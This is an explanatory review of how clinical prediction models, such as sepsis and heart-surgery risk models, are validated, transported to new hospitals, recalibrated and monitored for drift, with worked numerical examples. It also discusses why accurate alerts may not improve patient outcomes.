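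The setting probably helped, because emergency departments see many people with minor complaints, who are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The Epic model also reached an AUROC of about 0.90 in emergency departments. The AUPRC for Sepsis Watch was between 0.18 and 0.25, similar to the 0.24 for Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham, so Sepsis Watch may not produce fewer false alarms. But the AUPRC depends on the incidence of sepsis, so only a test of both models on the same patients could show which is better. Duke researchers took part in the study, so it was not fully independent.

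Researchers know little about why some models stay accurate at new hospitals and others don't. In the intensive-care review, the AUROC changed by almost the same amount for models that predicted death as for the rest, with a difference of 0.003 and a margin of error of about 0.02. This doesn't support the plausible idea that models stay accurate more often when they predict an unambiguous outcome, such as death, than when they predict an ambiguous one, such as sepsis.

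The type of data may matter more. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists internal and external results for models that detect Parkinson's disease. Several that used brain scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity did about as well on external data as on internal data. One such model's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.2%. Models that used speech or handwriting often did much worse on external data. One speech model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The balanced accuracy of a model that used movement and handwriting data fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when its developers left out one language at a time. Speech and handwriting vary with language, which could explain the difference. But one of the brain-activity models had an accuracy above 99% both internally and externally, which raises the suspicion of leakage or unusually easy test data.

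Local retraining is the usual explanation for the better results of Epic's second version, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Tufts team used the second version without retraining and got an AUROC by stay of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four health systems that had retrained theirs. The AUROC by prediction was much higher for the retrained model at Mass General Brigham (0.84) than for the standard one at Tufts (0.62), but the two teams calculated it differently. A hospital would have to run the retrained and standard models on the same patients to find out how much retraining helps.

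## Estimating performance in a new population before outcomes are known

A hospital considering a model of five-year cancer survival already has its patients' ages, diagnoses and test results, but won't know for five years who survived. Even when outcomes come quickly, a small hospital may need years to collect enough cases for a validation study. Statisticians have developed methods for estimating the model's performance in the meantime. These methods all use outcomes from patients elsewhere, so the estimates depend on how those patients differ from the hospital's own.

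### Telling two cohorts apart

Debray and colleagues measure the difference between two cohorts with a membership model:

1. Put the development and validation patients into one dataset and label each patient with their cohort.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the cohort from the original model's predictors and the outcome.
3. Calculate its AUROC. The closer it is to 0.5, the more alike the cohorts are.

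If the membership model can't tell the cohorts apart, an external validation tests only reproducibility, meaning whether the prediction model works on more patients of the same kind. Cross-validation tests that too. If the membership model separates the cohorts well, the validation tests transportability. For their model of blood clots in the leg veins, the results were:

| Cohort | AUROC of membership model | AUROC of clot model | Calibration intercept |
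|---|---|---|---|
| Development | – | 0.79 | 0 |
| First, primary care | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Second, primary care | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Third, hospital care | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The first cohort was nearly indistinguishable from the development data, yet the patients' actual odds of a clot were only about 60% of the predicted odds. The second cohort was the easiest to distinguish from the development data, but the predictions for it were almost exactly right on average. Although the membership model included the outcome, it barely detected the problem in the first cohort, because the lower incidence of clots there (16%, against 22% in development) gives an AUROC of only 0.53 by itself.

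A hospital that does not yet have outcome data has to leave outcomes out of the membership model, so that model can detect only differences in the predictors. A low AUROC for the membership model therefore does not guarantee that the prediction model will be well calibrated.

### Reweighting patients from elsewhere

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, go further and estimate performance itself. They use source patients, who have known outcomes and whose records did not go into building the model. The target patients are those at the new hospital. Each source patient with predictor values x gets a weight:

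w(x) = share of target patients with x / share of source patients with x

With many predictors, analysts can't count patients with every combination. They instead fit a membership model without the outcome and use each patient's odds of belonging to the target group, which are proportional to w(x). The estimated performance is then a weighted average of the source patients' prediction errors:

estimate = sum of (weight × error) / sum of weights

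Suppose a model predicts complications after an operation and has age group as its only predictor. The source hospital has mostly younger patients and the target hospital mostly older ones:

| | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Predicted complications | 40 (5%) | 40 (20%) | 80 |
| Observed complications | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 |
| Target patients | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
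| Weight | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | |
| Weighted predicted complications | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| Weighted observed complications | 15 | 210 | 225 |

The O:E ratio is 100/80 = 1.25 at the source hospital and an estimated 225/155 = 1.45 at the target hospital. The model underestimates the risk of older patients, and the target hospital has more of them. The method's main advantage is that its estimate is right even though the model is wrong. Weighting reduces precision because 200 older patients have to represent 700. The weighted sample gives about as much precision as roughly 390 unweighted patients.

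Steingrimsson and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. Patients with high values of the predictor were more common in the target population than in the source population, and their outcomes were harder to predict. Even a correctly specified model had a mean squared error of 45.8 in the target population, compared with 22.5 in the source population. The weighted estimate was also 45.8. For a misspecified model, the weighted estimate again matched the true error of 66.3, while the unweighted estimate was 34.5.

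The same idea works for other measures. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) defines sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC for a target population without outcome data. For the AUROC, each pair of patients has a weight equal to the product of their individual weights.

Sometimes the target hospital can't share patient records. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) proposes weighting the source patients to match the target hospital's summary statistics, which are easier to share and may already be published.

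### When the estimate is wrong

Reweighting depends on two assumptions:

- Patients with the same predictor values have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. In symbols, P(Y|X) is equal.
- The populations overlap, so that every kind of patient in the target population can also occur in the source population.

Nobody can test the first assumption without outcomes from the target hospital. Suppose that hospital gives its older patients a preventive drug that the model doesn't include, and their risk is 15% instead of 30%. It will have 15 + 105 = 120 complications, so the true O:E ratio is 120/155 = 0.77. The weighted estimate of 1.45 suggested that the predicted risks were too low, but they are too high, and the predictors can't reveal this.

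Overlap is easier to check. If 100 of the 1,000 target patients are on dialysis and the source hospital had no such patients, their weight would be 0.1/0, which is undefined. Dropping these patients leaves an estimate for only the other 900. Having two dialysis patients at the source hospital would hardly help, because each would get a weight of 50 and a single complication would count as 50. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that weighted estimates can also be poor when analysts estimate the weights badly, and proposes a more robust method.

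A hospital that doesn't know individual outcomes may still know roughly how common the outcome is. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, use this to examine violations of the first assumption. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, they suppose that

odds in the target population = e^η × odds in the source population

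for patients with the same predictor values. If η is 0, the assumption holds. Otherwise, analysts choose η so that the overall rate matches what the hospital expects. In the example with the preventive drug, a known rate of 12% gives e^η ≈ 0.45 and the correct O:E ratio of 0.77. But it also gives risks of 2% for younger patients and 16% for older ones, when the true risks are 5% and 15%, because the formula changes everyone's odds by the same factor.

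One study estimated how well a model predicting death within ten years of heart surgery would perform in a new population. The source patients had declined to join a randomised trial, and the target patients had surgery within it. Of the source patients, 18.6% died. When the study assumed a death rate between half and double that for the target patients, the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Part of that range comes from the death rate itself, since predicting the average risk for every patient would score 0.08 at the lowest rate and 0.23 at the highest. A hospital would still learn little about the model without a better estimate of its own death rate.

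An equal P(Y|X) is also only one of several assumptions that analysts could make. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) provides code for three, each of which predicts a test's performance from its results elsewhere and the new population's incidence. Applying them to the invented infection model, with the results from Hospital A and the 4% incidence at Hospital B, gives:

| What carries over | PPV at Hospital B | Patients flagged per 1,000 |
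|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative predictive value | 37% | 42 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 18% | 176 |
| Neither: the odds of being flagged and of each unmeasured cause fall by the same factor | 24% | 130 |

Hospital B can't check the PPV yet, but it can run the model and count the flagged patients. If the model flags about 176 in every 1,000, the predictive values can't have stayed the same, unless the hospital is wrong about its incidence. This check takes almost no work, but it can only rule out an assumption, not prove one, because different errors may cancel out.

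### Which differences between hospitals matter

The choice between these assumptions depends on why the hospitals differ. The causal inference researchers Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed selection diagrams to represent such differences. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain how these diagrams apply to clinical models in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*. Researchers draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, then add a selection variable for the patient's population, with arrows to whatever differs between the populations. If the selection variable gives no further information about the outcome once the predictors are known, P(Y|X) is the same in both populations.

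For a model that predicts heart disease, this distinguishes several cases:

- The target hospital has fewer smokers, and smoking is a predictor. This is a change in case mix, which reweighting can correct.
- The target hospital has a better treatment that the model doesn't include, such as the preventive drug above. Reweighting fails.
- The model diagnoses existing disease from symptoms, and the disease is rarer at the target hospital. Weighting by symptoms doesn't correct for this, because P(Y|X) changes.
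- Statin use is a predictor, and doctors at the target hospital prescribe statins only for very high cholesterol, which the model doesn't include. Patients on statins there have a higher risk than patients on statins elsewhere. Adding cholesterol to the predictors would solve the problem.

The statin case is easy to miss because the hospitals differ only in how doctors prescribe a drug that the model already includes. A diagram helps researchers notice such cases, but they have to know the causes to draw it. Ploddi and colleagues stress that these methods rely on prior knowledge of which relationships are stable.

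### Similarity between cohorts

Researchers would like a simpler rule, such as that a model will work wherever the patients are similar enough. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* helps them describe how the patients they tested a model on differ from those they care about, but does not quantify the difference. Two other studies from 2026 measure similarity and relate it to model performance.

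Bertsimas and colleagues, whose Baltimore model of bowel cancer recurrence failed in Graz, measured how much the joint distribution of predictors and outcomes differed between every pair of cohorts from six hospitals. Calibration was worse for less similar pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A hospital can't calculate this measure until it knows its own patients' outcomes.

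They therefore also tried the difference between two cohorts' five-year recurrence rates, which a hospital may know from earlier patients. The correlations were 0.80 and 0.74. For each of the five surgery-alone cohorts, the model from the cohort with the closest recurrence rate was the best or second-best calibrated of the four available. Matching recurrence rates is therefore a practical way to choose between published models.

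This is weaker evidence that similarity in general predicts performance. A model's average prediction tends to stay near the outcome rate in its development data, so the model will almost certainly be poorly calibrated in a population with a very different rate. For example, the Baltimore model failed in Graz, where recurrence was far less common. The 20 pairs in each analysis also came from only five cohorts, so they are not independent and the reported p-values are probably too small.

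A model can be well calibrated in a similar cohort and still not be useful. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, where recurrence was also relatively uncommon. But it predicted a risk between 20% and 45% for nearly everyone, and its decision curve largely overlapped the curve for treating everyone.

### Similarity between patients

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, instead measured how similar each patient was to the development patients. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to reconstruct them. A network trained on the development patients makes larger errors on patients unlike them, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is. Developers can share the trained network without sharing patient records, whereas a membership model needs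 both datasets each time.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days in 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They used internal–external cross-validation, leaving out one hospital at a time. The Brier score differed from the internal result at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5. When they weighted the external patients to resemble the development patients, the gap remained at Hospital 5 but shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that case mix caused most of the gap there.

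They suspect that P(Y|X) was different at Hospital 5, because mortality after weighting was 2.8% there and 3.4% in the development data. Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths, so the gap could also be due to chance. A difference in practice could also explain it. Surgeons at Hospital 5 went through the groin artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. Where the groin is the usual route, using another route may be a sign of diseased arteries, but at Hospital 5 it may just be a common choice. The same predictor value would then indicate a different risk, as with statins.

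They also split each hospital's patients into similar and dissimilar groups, counting patients as dissimilar if they were more unusual than 90% of the development patients. The Brier score was markedly worse for dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. Different death rates in the two groups could explain part of that, but the AUROC also differed.

A hospital can't repeat this whole analysis without outcomes, but it can calculate what share of its patients are dissimilar. About 10% would be normal, and a much higher share would be a reason not to rely on results from elsewhere.

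### Whether success on similar patients is enough

Whether a model that fails an external test is still worth using depends on where doctors will use it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that a model with poor results at Hospital 4 could still be suitable for the hospitals that developed it, because the drop in performance came mainly from patients who are rare at those hospitals. This argument does not justify using the model at Hospital 4, where those patients are part of the population being treated. Sperrin and colleagues would judge the model by its performance in that population.

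Hospital 4 could use the model only for similar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider this reasonable where few patients are dissimilar, as at Hospitals 2 and 3. But at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, a substantial share of patients would get no prediction, and doctors would need another way to assess them. In the example with two age groups, the model's predicted risks are correct for younger patients, but restricting it to them would exclude 70% of the target hospital's patients.

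The hospital would also have to decide what counts as a similar patient before looking at the results, so that nobody can search for a group in which a failed model looks good. Even a sensible definition doesn't protect against differences that the predictors don't capture, as in the first blood clot cohort.

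## Local testing, recalibration and monitoring after a model is installed

Results from other hospitals can't show how well a model will work for a particular hospital's patients. A hospital that installs a model therefore has to test it on its own records, adjust it if the predicted risks are wrong, and keep checking it. Researchers mostly agree on this, but disagree about whether local tests can replace external validation.

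### The dispute over external validation

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (2020), Futoma, Simons and colleagues imagine a large specialist hospital that prevents outbreaks of a contagious bowel infection by using a model to find high-risk patients. A rural partner hospital adopts the model but gets poor results because it lacks the first hospital's programme to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for the first hospital to give up its model. They argue that requiring models to work everywhere often makes them mediocre everywhere, because information about local practice is often highly predictive.

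Their position is milder than their title suggests. They accept that one model may work in many places for some tasks, such as diagnosing diabetic eye disease from images, and that a model meant to explain a disease shouldn't depend on local practice. They also want every model to be tested successfully on later patients at the hospital that uses it.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023). They propose recurring local validation, which has four steps:

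1. Test the model on the hospital's past records.
2. Run it in a silent evaluation.
3. Fine-tune it on the data from that evaluation.
4. Repeat the test at intervals for as long as the model is in use.

Software companies already maintain their models in roughly this way. Like Sperrin and colleagues, Youssef and colleagues object that researchers often test models on whatever data are available. They add that a model's usefulness depends on what local staff do with the output, which researchers can't learn from an external dataset. Nigam Shah, one of Youssef's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that he would suspect something was wrong with a hospital readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

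*From bedside to bench* (2026) defends external validation as essential for any tool intended for use beyond the place where it was developed. It agrees that researchers must repeat the tests as populations and care change, but warns that testing a model after deployment has its own difficulties.

Local testing is difficult for small hospitals because they have few cases. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) used records from all 16 Dutch heart surgery centres, which together had about 103 deaths every three months. At that rate, an average centre would need about four years to reach 100 deaths. *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the article by Youssef and colleagues, argues that even a few weeks of local data can help. It cites a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to covid-19 in the first weeks of the pandemic.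 A few weeks of data can be enough for common outcomes, but not for deaths after heart surgery.

The longer version also discusses whether a hospital without data could use a model that did well on similar patients elsewhere. Its objections are that nobody has a validated measure of similarity and that hospitals with similar patients may differ in equipment and routines. These are good reasons for a pilot phase, but results from elsewhere still have some value.

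A model that needs adjusting at every hospital may have learned little about the disease, depending on how much has to change. If each hospital only has to correct for its own incidence, most of what the model learned has carried over, but if each has to re-estimate every coefficient, only the list of predictors has. Local tests can also miss a model's reliance on shortcuts. The hip-fracture network that Badgeley and colleagues studied seemed to rely on hospital variables such as the scanner, so it could pass a test at its own hospital and fail when the hospital bought a new scanner. A test at another hospital might reveal that weakness in advance.

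Neither side accepts one good external result as proof, and their recommendations overlap. Van Calster and colleagues, who want tests in many places, also recommend a local study before a hospital uses a model and monitoring afterwards.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a supplier should show before the first hospital installs its model. A hospital choosing between five sepsis models is unlikely to run all five silently, so it needs results from elsewhere to shorten the list. Local tests should therefore follow external tests, and the word "replace" is too strong. The longer version of the article suggests that external validation may not be necessary, but the published version omits this suggestion.

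### Four ways to update a model

If a local test shows that the predicted risks are wrong, the hospital or the supplier can update the model in four main ways. Each estimates more from local data than the one before:

1. **New intercept:** logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk). Local data supply one number, a.
2. **New intercept and slope:** logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk). Local data supply two numbers.
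3. **Refitting:** keep the predictors but estimate every coefficient again.
4. **Retraining:** build the model again from the start, including the choice of predictors and settings.

The first two are forms of recalibration. They leave the ranking of patients unchanged as long as b is positive, so they can't improve the AUROC. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) lists some options in between, such as adding a predictor or adjusting only the end points of each tree in a model made of decision trees.

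The invented infection model needs only a new intercept. Its developers built it at Hospital A, where the incidence was 10%, and it moves to Hospital B, where the incidence is 4%:

1. The odds of infection are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 at Hospital A and 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417 at Hospital B.
2. Their ratio is 0.0417/0.111 = 0.375, so a = ln(0.375) = −0.98.
3. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 0.375 gives 0.094.
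4. Converted back, the risk is 0.094/1.094, or about 8.6%.

Correcting the predictions changes who gets treated. At Hospital B, a corrected risk of 10% corresponds to an old prediction of about 23%. The earlier table gives results for a nearby threshold of 20% on the old predictions. At that threshold, the model would flag about 94 patients per 1,000 instead of 176, and the flagged group would include 26 patients who get an infection instead of 32. The net benefit at a 10% risk threshold would rise from 0.016 to about 0.019.

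The calculation is valid if the original risks were right at Hospital A and predictor values have the same distribution at both hospitals, among infected patients and among uninfected patients. It fails if the incidence is lower because the case mix differs. For example, if the model that correctly gives younger patients a risk of 5% and older patients 20% moves from a hospital where half the patients are older to one where a tenth are, the incidence falls from 12.5% to 6.5%, but every prediction is still right. Correcting for the lower incidence would wrongly cut the older patients' risk from 20% to 11%.

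A hospital can avoid this mistake by using regression to estimate *a* from its own patients' predictions and outcomes instead of from the two incidences. The estimate would be about −0.98 in the infection example and about 0 in the example with two age groups. Multiplying every risk by the O:E ratio is also wrong. At Hospital B, where the ratio is about 0.5, this would turn a predicted 60% into 30%, but the correct figure is 36%.

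Sometimes recalibration has to correct the slope as well as the intercept. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports an external test of a model that predicts the risk of thyroid cancer resistant to radioactive iodine. The AUROC was close to 0.90, but the O:E ratio was 0.613 and the calibration slope only 0.304. If two patients have predicted risks of 10% and 90%, their predicted odds differ by a factor of 81. With that slope, their actual odds differ by a factor of about 4. A new intercept would shift both predicted risks but leave the gap between them far too wide.

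### How much local data each update needs

An update based on too few patients can replace a real error with a larger random one. There doesn't seem to be an agreed minimum number of patients for each step. If the outcome is uncommon and D local patients have had it, the standard error of a new intercept is about 1/√D, so the update improves the intercept on average if the old one was wrong by more than that.

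For the slope, the standard error depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. The model of blood clots in the leg veins needed 529 patients with a clot for an interval from 0.9 to 1.1, which implies a standard error of about 1.17/√D. The break-even points are then:

| What is wrong with the old model | Patients with the outcome needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Predicted odds 2.7 times too high (Hospital B) | Fewer than 10 |
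| Predicted odds 20% too high | About 30 |
| Slope of 0.7 | About 15 |
| Slope of 0.9 | About 140 |

An update based on a sample this small is as likely to disappoint as to help, so a cautious hospital would want a sample several times larger. Large errors are worth correcting early, but small ones are better left until the hospital has collected more data.

Refitting a model's coefficients takes much more local data than estimating a new intercept. Each coefficient estimated from local data adds roughly the same amount of overfitting, so to be worthwhile, refitting 20 coefficients has to improve the fit about 20 times as much as a new intercept would have to. *A Transfer Learning Approach* notes that full refitting is usually not the first choice because it discards the original dataset for one that is often smaller. Retraining a model with hundreds of predictors takes even more data. Epic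 recommends 35,000 encounters for its sepsis model, which would include about 1,400 cases at an incidence of 4%.

With enough data, the larger updates can improve a model's performance. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) describes a model with 20 predictors that worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it there. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) found that in intensive care, simple models built only on local data often did better than complex ones from elsewhere. A hospital with few cases should still start by updating the intercept, and test any updated model on later patients.

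### How models go out of date

A model that fits a hospital today can drift, meaning its performance changes over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, already overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths had fallen from 0.73 to 0.37. The predictions rose partly because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Meanwhile, surgery and anaesthesia had improved. The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

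When Hickey and colleagues (2013) let a heart surgery model change over time, its intercept fell steadily. The effect of an urgent operation stayed about the same, but surgery on the thoracic aorta became less risky than the fixed model assumed. Updating the intercept would therefore have corrected much, but not all, of the error.

EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012. Van Dijk and colleagues tested it on 103,404 Dutch cardiac operations from 2013 to 2019, and it overestimated the risk of death in every quarter. The ratio of observed to expected deaths varied between 0.50 and 0.95, while the AUROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.89. The overestimation did not clearly worsen over time, so the model seems to have fitted Dutch patients badly from the start. An earlier study at one Dutch centre had found that predicted risks were too low, so a single national correction could have made that centre's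 predictions worse.

How much a model's calibration drifts also depends on the type of model. The seven kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals all kept their AUROC but overestimated the risk in later years. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* that the overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Regression itself may not be the problem, because Davis (2017) found in her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, that a regression model with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as a random forest when predicting death within 30 days.

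In these studies calibration failed while the AUROC held, which is usual but not universal. When Fridgeirsson (2025) followed models of severe covid-19 through the pandemic, their discrimination changed too, peaking during the Alpha and Delta waves. For deaths, the average difference between predicted and observed risks never exceeded 0.025, though such a small difference is easy to achieve when few patients die.

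Calibration drift doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for predicting sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals over several years. The AUROCs didn't change significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but net benefit at the relevant thresholds did not. Most of the researchers worked for the company that developed the models, so an independent check would be useful.

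### Monitoring a model in use

Outcomes may take months to arrive, but some faults show up sooner in a model's inputs and predictions. Staff can track the share of patients flagged, the average predicted risk, the share of missing values for each predictor, and the number and ages of the patients. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a hospital that shut down a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled during the covid-19 pandemic. These checks can't detect every problem. If a new treatment halves patients' risk but their recorded data look the same as before, the model's error will show up only in the outcomes.

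Once outcomes are known, the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) is a sensible first check because it needs relatively few patients and calibration usually fails first. A control chart helps staff distinguish real changes from chance by plotting a result for each period. Staff investigate any result outside set limits, which are often three standard deviations on either side of the expected value.

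Suppose Hospital B does 1,000 operations a year and has corrected its infection model. It expects ten infections a quarter, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the limits are 0.7 and 19.3. Only a quarter with no infections or at least 20 would trigger an investigation. If the true rate doubled, the chart would signal in about half of all quarters. If the rate halved, as the death rate nearly did relative to EuroSCORE's predictions, the chart would signal in fewer than 1% of quarters.

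A cumulative chart detects slow drift better than separate quarterly checks because it adds up the differences between observed and expected cases. If ten infections were expected each quarter but only five occurred, the total after a year would be 20 below expectation. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 6.2 over four quarters, so the shortfall would be more than three standard deviations. Analysts have to set the chart's alarm limits carefully, because repeatedly checking a running total increases false alarms.

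The hospital should decide in advance what each signal will lead to. A reasonable plan might be:

| Signal | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients jumps within days | Broken data feed, new assay or epidemic | Check the data at once, and suspend alerts if they are unsafe |
| O:E ratio outside its limits, slope near 1 | Change in incidence or treatment | New intercept |
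| Slope well below 1 | Changed relation between predictors and outcome | New intercept and slope, or refitting |
| AUROC falls although case mix is similar | Changed measurements or practice | Investigate, then refit or retrain |
| Net benefit no higher than treating everyone or no one | Any of these | Stop using the model until it is repaired |

Davis and colleagues advise updating models whenever performance drifts quickly, not only at fixed times such as once or twice a year. The supplier may be unable to update a model at once if a regulator has to approve the change first. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a non-profit, advised buyers to agree on how to notice failures and who may switch a device off. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help it develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after installation.

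A working model can appear to fail because successful treatment prevents the outcomes it predicted. Suppose the corrected infection model flags 94 patients at Hospital B, 26 of whom would get an infection without preventive treatment, and treatment prevents half of those infections. Total infections fall from 40 to 27, and the O:E ratio falls to 0.67. If the hospital then lowers the model's intercept, some patients who need the treatment will no longer get it. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which using a model could impair its own later performance and that of other models. Before updating a model, staff should check whether treatment of flagged patients explains the change.

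### How many hospitals test their models

In the US, most hospitals that use predictive models say they test at least some of them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using such models in 2024. Among the users, the shares were:

| Type of evaluation | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
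|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| After installation | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

A study of the 2023 survey gives lower figures, which other publications often repeat. Citing the study, Healthcare Dive reports that only 61% of hospitals tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. These figures probably count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since they nearly match the table's column for those hospitals.

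Even the higher figures are little evidence of how good the tests were. Hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those invited took part in 2024, and 15% of users didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) explains that the survey asked about evaluation with data from the "hospital or health system". A small hospital could therefore answer yes because its parent organisation had tested the model on pooled data, which could hide poor performance at that hospital, as with Hospital E in the first example.

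Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to test models locally. According to Healthcare Dive, local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to larger health systems. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) adds that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to test. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, raise the same concern about differences between countries, because regions with little data are also poorly represented when developers build models. A hospital with 30 cases a year can detect and correct a large error in the intercept within a year, but it can't measure the slope or the AUROC precisely. It has to rely on other hospitals' results for those measures, so it would be harmed most if suppliers stopped doing external validation.

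## From accurate predictions to better outcomes for patients

A model can pass every local test and stay well calibrated for years without helping any patients. A prediction helps only if it reaches someone in time, adds to what they already know and leads to an action that works. A validation study, even a silent evaluation on live data, can't show whether that happens, because nobody acts on the predictions.

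### Why an accurate alert may change nothing

Epic's deterioration model has done fairly well in external tests. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) describes its introduction on a 30-bed unit at a large US teaching hospital. Coloured icons in the record marked patients at high risk, and the senior nurse on duty was supposed to examine those patients. The study compared 156 high-risk patients from before the change with 145 from after it. In both periods, staff had typically acted about six to eight hours before the alert appeared, so it mostly gave them information they already had. Nurses acknowledged only 18.6% of alerts. Mortality was 10.3% before and 13.1% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most nurses wanted alerts that interrupt them, but those would still have come too late.

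An early warning also doesn't help patients unless it makes something happen sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, reports the LungIMPACT trial of software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Among the 558 patients found to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 without it, which was not a significant difference.

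UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, points out that the trial did not change the rest of the care pathway. In an earlier trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), immediate reporting by trained staff halved the time to diagnosis, probably because patients quickly went on to have CT scans. Hospitals that want faster diagnoses should probably shorten the wait for CT before buying software to sort the X-rays.

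Sometimes staff don't use the tool. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 British general practices and gave 96 of them a stethoscope with algorithms to detect heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. Over a year, those practices diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). They had 701,933 registered patients and used the device for 12,725 examinations, about one for every 55 patients. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes one of the researchers as saying that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and worked poorly with their record systems.

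### When the model changes the outcomes it predicts

Monitoring a model's accuracy can't settle whether it helps either, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Take an invented model of death in hospital that gives 100 patients a risk of 40% and another 100 a risk of 10%. In past records, both risks are exactly right. Now consider two ways of using it:

- Nobody used to get a certain drug. Doctors now give it to the high-risk patients, and it prevents three-quarters of their deaths.
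- Everybody used to get intensive care. Doctors now withhold it from the high-risk patients because they expect it to be futile, and 70 of them die instead of 40.

| | Deaths among 100 high-risk patients | Deaths among 100 low-risk patients | AUROC | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | 40 | 10 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| High-risk patients get the drug | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| High-risk patients lose intensive care | 70 | 10 | 0.81 | 1.6 |

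The model looks no better than chance when the drug saves 30 lives, yet it seems to rank patients better than before when withholding intensive care leads to 30 more deaths. In the second case, the O:E ratio of 1.6 does indicate that something has changed, but the usual response, updating the model, would make matters worse. The predicted risk for high-risk patients would rise to 70%, calibration would be perfect again, and intensive care would look even more futile.

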